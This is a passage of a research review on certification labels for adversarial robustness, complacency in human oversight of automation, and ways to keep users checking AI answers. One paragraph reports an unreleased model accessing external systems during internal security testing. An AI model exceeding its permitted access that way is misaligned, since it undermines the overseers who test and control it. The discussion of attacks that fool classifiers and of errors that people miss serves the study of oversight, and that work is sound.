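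These results are encouraging for qualities users can observe, but less so for robustness. Participants in the bacteria experiment could correct the impression a certificate gave them by watching the system make mistakes. A driver whose car has a certified but fragile sign classifier might see no evidence against the certificate for years, so its early effect on trust could last much longer.

### Why labels sometimes have no effect

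Other experiments have found much weaker effects. In Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues' *In seal we trust?* (2024), seals generally didn't change people's trust in AI systems. Trust rose only among people who trusted the seal's issuer. OwnYourAI's *Explained or Certified?*, a summary of a 436-person study, also reports that seals had no effect on trust, although explanations improved people's understanding of the system. By contrast, *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) concludes that certification labels increase adoption by raising trust.

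Who issues a label could explain part of the disagreement. Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award labels, and 49% of participants named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company. A seal from an unknown body may do little to raise trust among people with these preferences.

A second possible explanation is that labels matter most when people are undecided. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, describe a theory that labels have the largest effect on trust in systems that seem moderately trustworthy, and little effect on trust in those that people already trust or distrust strongly. Scharowski and colleagues' results fit this theory, since the label raised trust more where trust started near the middle of the scale. But this could also be because ratings that start at 49 have more room to rise than ratings that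 start at 67.

Fischer and colleagues also interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI or software, about labels modelled on the European Union's energy labels. The labels summarized an image classifier's accuracy and resource use. Interviewees liked being able to compare models quickly. One compared the label to those on washing machines and called it "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". Interviewees disagreed about whether companies should certify themselves.

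*Why So Skeptical?* reports an online experiment with 757 participants on seals that vouch for websites. Participants who were sceptical of a seal mistrusted the provider more and felt less protected. A company that buys a meaningless seal could therefore lose trust among the customers who examine it most carefully.

Wischnewski and colleagues found that, of the kinds of seal they studied, participants understood verification seals the least, although they wanted verification the most. A robustness certificate is a form of verification, so it may appeal strongly to people who can't tell what it covers.

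### What AI companies offer now

The largest AI companies mostly provide assurances about their safety practices as a whole. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices align with laws in California and Europe. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's use of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can include evidence about robustness, but when a company writes its own, the assurance still comes from the company itself.

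Outside checks are about to become more common. In early December 2026, the White House's AI task force and six companies agreed on deadlines for a voluntary accord. By 31 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX must each form an internal team and hire an external auditor, both to monitor the safety of their models, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

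The accord has no penalties for missing a deadline, and the companies will hire their auditors before the standards are due in January. Scharowski and colleagues' interviewees wanted independent auditors with no financial ties to the companies they assess, and an auditor whom the company hires and pays may not qualify. OpenAI has said it supports a California bill on standards for AI auditors. Such standards could make auditors' work easier to compare.

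The incidents that companies disclose could also affect public trust. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal security testing, and that the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. Some people may trust a company more for admitting a problem and stopping work, while others may learn only that its safeguards failed.

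Public trust in AI is low. NIM, a German market-research institute, found that 21% of respondents trusted AI companies and their promises, and 20% trusted AI itself. A single measurement can't show how trust responds to audits or incidents. Researchers would have to survey the same people before and after news of an audit or incident. The survey would also need to cover companies not involved, because other news about AI could change trust in all of them. Researchers could also check whether an incident reduces trust more when the company has an outside auditor, as the experiment on certified systems suggests it might.

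### When it makes sense to rely on a label

People who can't test a model themselves can reasonably rely on a label. By Jacovi and Miller's standard, their trust is warranted if the model would lose the label when engineers removed its defences.

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the certifier. Let $b$ be the share of models that are robust, $t$ the chance that a robust model gets the label, and $u$ the chance that a fragile one does. If every company applies for the label, the share of labelled models that are robust is

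$$\Pr(\text{robust}\mid\text{label})=\frac{b\,t}{b\,t+(1-b)\,u}$$

Suppose half of all models are robust. If a certifier passes 90% of the robust ones and 10% of the fragile ones, 90% of labelled models will be robust, and users learn a lot from the label. If it passes 90% of both kinds, only half the labelled models will be robust, and users learn nothing from the label, even though it looks the same to them.

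A certifier first has to test competently, which includes choosing the right attacks. One that used only the weaker of Rajhans and Khawarey's two attacks would easily have passed their XGBoost phishing detector.

The reporting also has to be honest. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, point out that developers may be tempted to misrepresent their systems' performance, and that outsiders often lack the access to check. Even accurate test results can mislead if companies choose which ones to publish. Suppose a company takes a fragile model to five certifiers, each with an independent 10% chance of passing it by mistake. The chance that at least one passes it is 41%. If every company did this, only about 71% of labelled models would be robust, even though the certifiers were no less careful. To prevent this, companies would have to publish failed tests as well as successful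 ones.

Finally, issuers have to withdraw a label when the model no longer meets its criteria. WIK's *Trust in data processing*, which identified 49 seals and certificates relevant to small and medium-sized businesses, notes that such marks show that a product met the criteria on a given date. The Swiss label lasts three years, with two audits in that time. A new attack or an update to the model can make a robustness result outdated much sooner. A minor update invalidates even a smoothing certificate, which new attacks can't break within its radius.

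Withdrawing a label works only if users notice. Scharowski and colleagues observe that a product without a label may have failed an audit or may never have had one. A certifier that quietly withdraws a label makes a failed product look like an untested one, which Pfeuffer's participants would have rated about average. A label with several levels, or a public list of failures, would give users clearer information. Certifiers would also need to stop companies from using labels they haven't earned. Scharowski and colleagues mention that some products carry Europe's CE mark without meeting the required standards.

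A good label for the model may not be enough for a high-risk use. Experts in another study summarized by OwnYourAI wanted medical certification to assess the doctor and the AI working together. Patients would benefit little from a robust model if its certificate led doctors to stop checking its answers.

### How to tell an informative label from a decorative one

The first part of a test, which needs no participants, would compare models with and without a certifier's label. Researchers would match the models for clean accuracy and attack them with methods the certifier hadn't used. If the labelled models did no better, the label wouldn't be evidence of robustness to those attacks, however much people trusted it.

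The second part would test whether people can distinguish a good certifier from a bad one. Each participant would use either a robust network or a fragile one with the same clean accuracy. One certifier would award labels based on a competent attack test, and the other would award them by coin toss. Both would use the same logo, but participants could read each certifier's record, such as how many of the last 20 models it labelled later resisted an independent attack. Another group would see no labels.

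Participants would rate their trust and say what they thought the label covered, including whether it meant that tape couldn't fool the network. The researchers would also measure switching in a paid task that included attacked pictures. Each group would need about 180 people to detect a nine-point difference in trust, the size Scharowski and colleagues found for high-stakes uses, if ratings varied as much as in that survey.

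Halfway through, the researchers would replace some of the robust networks with fragile ones. The competent certifier would test the replacements and withdraw its label from those that failed, while the coin-toss certifier would leave its labels in place. If people were responding to quality, their trust should fall when the competent certifier withdrew a label, and the coin-toss labels should have had little effect from the start. If people trusted both certifiers' labels equally, publishing the certifiers' records would not be enough to protect users, and a regulator would have to stop bad certifiers from issuing labels.

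## Whether more trust in a robust model makes people safer

If users trust a robust model more, because of a label or because they have seen it work, they may check its answers less. This is a risk even when their trust is warranted, because a robust model still sometimes fails, and people who have stopped checking could miss failures they would have caught before.

An invented example shows how this could cancel the benefit. A model gives wrong answers in 20% of attacked cases, and its wary users catch 60% of those errors, so 8% of attacked cases end in an uncaught error. Engineers then halve the failure rate to 10%, but users relax and catch only 15% of the errors. Uncaught errors rise to 8.5% of attacked cases, which leaves users slightly worse off under attack than before.

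### When weaker checking cancels better robustness

Let $f$ be the share of attacked cases in which the model fails, and $d$ the share of those failures that users catch. The share of attacked cases that end in an uncaught error is

$$U=f(1-d)$$

Suppose engineers lower the failure rate from $f_1$ to $f_2$, and the catch rate falls from $d_1$ to $d_2$. Users lose the whole benefit if $f_2(1-d_2)\ge f_1(1-d_1)$, which is the same as

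$$\frac{1-d_2}{1-d_1}\;\ge\;\frac{f_1}{f_2}$$

A more robust model makes people safer unless the share of errors that users miss grows by at least the factor by which the failure rate shrinks. In the example, the failure rate shrinks by a factor of 2, and the share missed grows from 40% to 85%, a factor of about 2.1. The new model would have made users safer if they had still caught more than 20% of its errors.

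Weaker checking can only do so much damage, because users can't miss more than all of the errors. Setting $d_2=0$ shows that a complete loss of checking cancels the improvement only if

$$1-\frac{f_2}{f_1}\;\le\;d_1$$

The left side is the proportion by which the failure rate falls. If that proportion is larger than the share of errors users used to catch, people are safer even if they stop checking entirely. The worry is therefore most serious when users are good at catching errors and the gain in robustness is modest. For example, a driver who can read a taped speed-limit sign has a lot of useful checking to give up, while someone who can't read a medical scan has almost none.

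Adversarial training cut the failure rate of Bhusal and colleagues' network on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures from 95.2% to 45.7%, a fall of 52%. Users who trusted the robust network more could lose that benefit only if they had been catching more than half of the ordinary network's errors under attack. That is plausible, since most people can recognize the objects in these pictures, such as cats and airplanes.

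But trust in a model's resistance to tampering does the most harm when users extend it to the model's other predictions, because they then miss ordinary errors, and the adversarially trained network makes more of those. With one attack in 1,000 pictures, users who caught 60% of the ordinary network's roughly 92 errors would miss about 37. If they caught only 15% of the robust network's 195 errors, they would miss about 166, and hardly any of those would involve an attack.

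### What happens when automation seldom fails

Automation researchers call the decline in checking complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on it and concluded that it occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices. A clerk whose only task is checking a classifier might stay alert however much they trust it, while a security analyst with thousands of alerts a day has good reason to focus on other work.

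Researchers who pooled 18 experiments found a trade-off between performance when automation works and performance when it breaks down. They ranked the systems in each experiment by how much of the work the automation did, then compared that ranking with how well people performed. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if performance improves at every step up in automation and −1 if it gets worse at every step. The averages were:

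| Outcome as automation did more | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The trade-off looked much sharper in the six experiments where the automation went from presenting information to choosing an action. The averages were 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the second average is based on little data.

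These results apply only loosely to robustness. The experimenters varied how much the automation did, not how often it failed. A complete breakdown is also obvious, whereas an attacked classifier gives an answer that looks like any other. Tau shows only whether performance rose or fell, so it can't supply a catch rate for the formula. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the choice of the 18 experiments reasonable, but doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces, where behaviour emerges from many interacting parts.

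Two experiments on monitoring come closer. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people watch several automated displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. People overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and they did worse when they were busier. A successful attack on a malware detector produces a miss, the kind of failure that people are worse at noticing.

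In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021) had 73 participants monitor three search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two mistakes, one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants caught the miss, while 67% caught the false alarm. Trust fell among people who noticed the failures and rose among those who didn't. Users' trust in a model can therefore rise even after an attack makes it fail, if they don't notice the failure.

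Sibley and colleagues didn't compare their system with a less reliable one, so the 34% could reflect how hard the miss was to spot. Large improvements in reliability are also hard for complacency to offset. Going from 70% to 95% reliable cuts failures by 83%, so complacency could cancel the gain only if people had been catching at least 83% of the failures before.

### People also miss the errors of unreliable AI

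In recent experiments with AI advice, people have missed many of the AI's errors even when they had little reason to trust it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode wrong advice in 9.7% of all trials and right advice in 20.8%, so they rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice.

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and laypeople made decisions about tutoring, some with an AI's suggestions. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and laypeople 76%. They would have made some of these mistakes anyway, but people who saw no suggestions made significantly fewer on the same questions.

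*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes five experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. People with access to the advice almost never admitted that they didn't know. When accuracy earned them nothing, they answered more questions than people without the AI but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers that they would otherwise have gotten right.

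Low catch rates weaken the argument that robustness makes people less safe, because users who already miss most errors can't miss many more if they check less. In the experiment with the 75% accurate AI, cutting the AI's errors by more than 39% would have reduced the number of uncaught errors, even if people had then accepted all its answers. But low catch rates also mean that a company shouldn't rely on its users to stop the attacks its model doesn't resist.

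Programmers now face this problem with agents that write and run code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people Python tasks and a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it had a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect, and sometimes it visibly failed the checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they missed them. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others misread evidence of it.

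Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described becoming complacent: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another had started checking its output again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. The interviews did not show how long this renewed caution lasts.

### A simulation of users who learn from failures

If visible failures keep people alert, a robust model may leave them less prepared. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) simulated this process in *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems*, a year before their experiment on persuasive explanations. They argue that security researchers have neglected it. They searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples published between 2021 and 2025, using keywords, a comparison of abstracts and manual checks, and found nine that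 dealt seriously with human topics. Four were about trust, three about ethics and society, and two about how people perceive altered inputs. None was mainly about how attacks affect people's decisions. A search based on abstracts probably missed some papers, but even ten times as many would be only about 1% of the list.

The simulated user has a reliance score and updates it after each task:

$$r^*_{i+1}=\alpha\,r^*_i+(1-\alpha)\,r_{i+1},\qquad r_{i+1}=\gamma D_{i+1}+(1-\gamma)I_{i+1}$$

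Here $r^*_i$ is the user's reliance at task $i$, and $\alpha$ is the weight given to the past. The new information, $r_{i+1}$, has two parts. $D_{i+1}$ scores how well the model did on the previous task. $I_{i+1}$ combines the user's self-confidence, the risk and complexity of the task, and time pressure, none of which depend on the model's record. $\gamma$ sets the relative weight of the two parts. The user accepts the model's answer if reliance reaches a threshold, and otherwise decides alone.

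Fan and colleagues set $\alpha$ at 0.8, the starting reliance at 0.8 and the threshold at 0.7. In one version, an attacked task gets a score of 0.3. If reliance depends only on the model's record, the first such failure lowers it to $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.3=0.70$, which is just enough for the user to keep accepting answers. A second failure lowers it to 0.62, and the user starts to decide alone.

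Over ten simulated tasks, the harm levelled off after a few attacks and sometimes fell as attacks became more frequent. Repeated errors made the user stop relying on the model, so later attacks could not mislead them. While the model's record stayed good, the user kept accepting its answers and remained exposed to the next failure. Lu and colleagues' bird experiment fits the first part of this result, though its effect was small.

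No people took part in the simulation, and its result depends heavily on the assumptions. The most important assumption is that users are right 90% of the time and the model only 80%. A simulated user who abandons the model therefore makes half as many ordinary errors, so distrust does no harm. In Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiments, by contrast, the model was more accurate than nearly everyone, so abandoning it would have made most people less accurate. Attacks did much more harm when Fan and colleagues lowered the user's accuracy from 80% to 20%. They also did more harm when users had a lower threshold for accepting answers.

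The simulation also lowers the model's score after an attack even if a real person would have noticed nothing. In Sibley and colleagues' study, participants trusted the automation more after failures they missed, so real users could take much longer than simulated ones to stop relying on the model.

The published settings are also incomplete. In the simulation that varied the number of attacks, a model the user trusts always gets a score between 0.7 and 1. If its record were all that mattered, reliance could never fall below the threshold of 0.7. The loss of reliance must therefore come from the other influences, whose weights Fan and colleagues don't give, or from a rule they don't state. They acknowledge that real reliance varies far more between people and situations than their fixed, linear rule allows. The simulation is best read as a precise description of how a good record could leave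 people exposed, but it can't show how often that happens.

### What distrust costs

Both overtrusting a model and ignoring a good one do harm. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, distinguish misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (neglecting it when it would have helped). Disuse can cost money, as with the paper-mill operators Lee and See describe, and patients can die if doctors reject correct diagnoses. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study usually rejected correct diagnoses when their trust was low.

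In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants rejected about 10 pieces of wrong advice and 21 pieces of right advice in every 100 trials. They responded appropriately 64% of the time, but would have reached 75% by following all the advice. Their scepticism was worthwhile only if accepting wrong advice does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as rejecting right advice. That is plausible when a misread sign makes a car accelerate, but less plausible for a music recommendation.

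In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams that answered questions with AI help failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. These percentages have different totals, so they don't show which mistake was more common. But both were rare, so over-reliance isn't inevitable.

Making users more suspicious of a robust model would therefore replace one kind of error with another. Better calibration requires what Raees and Papangelis call appropriate reliance, which means that people tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. In the experiment with the 75% accurate AI, changing how the advice was broken up affected how often people followed it but not how well they told right advice from wrong.

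### Ways to keep people checking

Showing users how uncertain a model is may not stop them from following its wrong recommendations. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, tested this with 175 adults, who compared the sizes of crowds and told similar animals apart. Every participant answered some questions with no extra information and others where they could, or had to, watch short videos about the training data, the model's design, its accuracy on similar cases and the numbers behind its prediction. All four kinds of information made people follow the recommendations more, whether they were right or wrong. People accepted wrong recommendations on tasks they usually did well, even when the model's numbers for two animals were nearly equal. The videos for one question could also take up to two minutes to watch. Showing uncertainty may work even less well under attack, because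 an attacker who can change a model's answer may also be able to raise its confidence.

Another remedy is to have people form their own judgment first, which gives them something to compare with the model's answer. They may still abandon that judgment when it is right. Papenmeier and colleagues' participants judged every tweet for themselves first, yet those who saw influential words gave up a right answer for the classifier's wrong one more than a third of the time.

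A stronger measure is to hide the AI's answer altogether. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* compared people who saw the AI's two most likely answers with people who worked without help. Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, which wasn't a significant gain. The researchers interpret this as a sign of over-reliance, although the wrong answers didn't make people do worse than they did alone. They found no such imbalance when people instead solved smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers. This approach requires someone to divide up the questions, and people have to do more of the work.

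A company could also reverse the roles and have the AI check the person's work. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues for this arrangement. The most dangerous errors are those that the person and the AI share, as when someone accepts a wrong answer without thinking. An AI that only audits a person's work will also make mistakes, but mostly not on the cases where the person's attention lapsed, so even an imperfect auditor can improve safety. This is an argument about how errors combine, and the arrangement gives up the time people save by letting the AI go first.

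In continuous work such as driving or monitoring, operators can take back control from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes this as a well-established way to prevent complacency, and presents a computer model of human performance that reproduces the effect. But when the automation is better than the operator, each manual period temporarily lowers performance.

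Asking users to correct a model can distort their trust in it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people 90 pictures in which a system had supposedly marked human faces, with 18 mistakes. Everyone judged whether the marking in each picture was right, and some people also corrected the mistakes, believing the system would learn from them. Those who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% during the session. If a company used such corrections to make its model more robust, the people who made them might not recognize the improvement.

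Smaller changes to the interface have had small effects. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compares prompts that make people think harder about an AI's plan for a piece of writing. Prompts about the plan's assumptions were slightly better than what-if prompts at helping people judge whether the plan contained errors (Cramér's V = 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1). *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) presents a display that sets out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent has made. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate, so the added confidence could make complacency worse.

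Rewards for accuracy had a clearer benefit in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. People offered them consulted the AI less, gave more correct answers and admitted ignorance somewhat more often, though still far less often than people without the AI. The advice in those experiments was mostly wrong, so consulting it less was bound to help. With a good model, the same reward might lead people to miss useful advice.

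Companies could also make the remaining failures easier to see. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had little trouble with faulty code once a check had failed. Similarly, software could warn users of an image classifier when an input shows signs of tampering. The warnings would have to be accurate, because the security practitioners in Mink and colleagues' study were quick to drop tools that raised too many false alarms.
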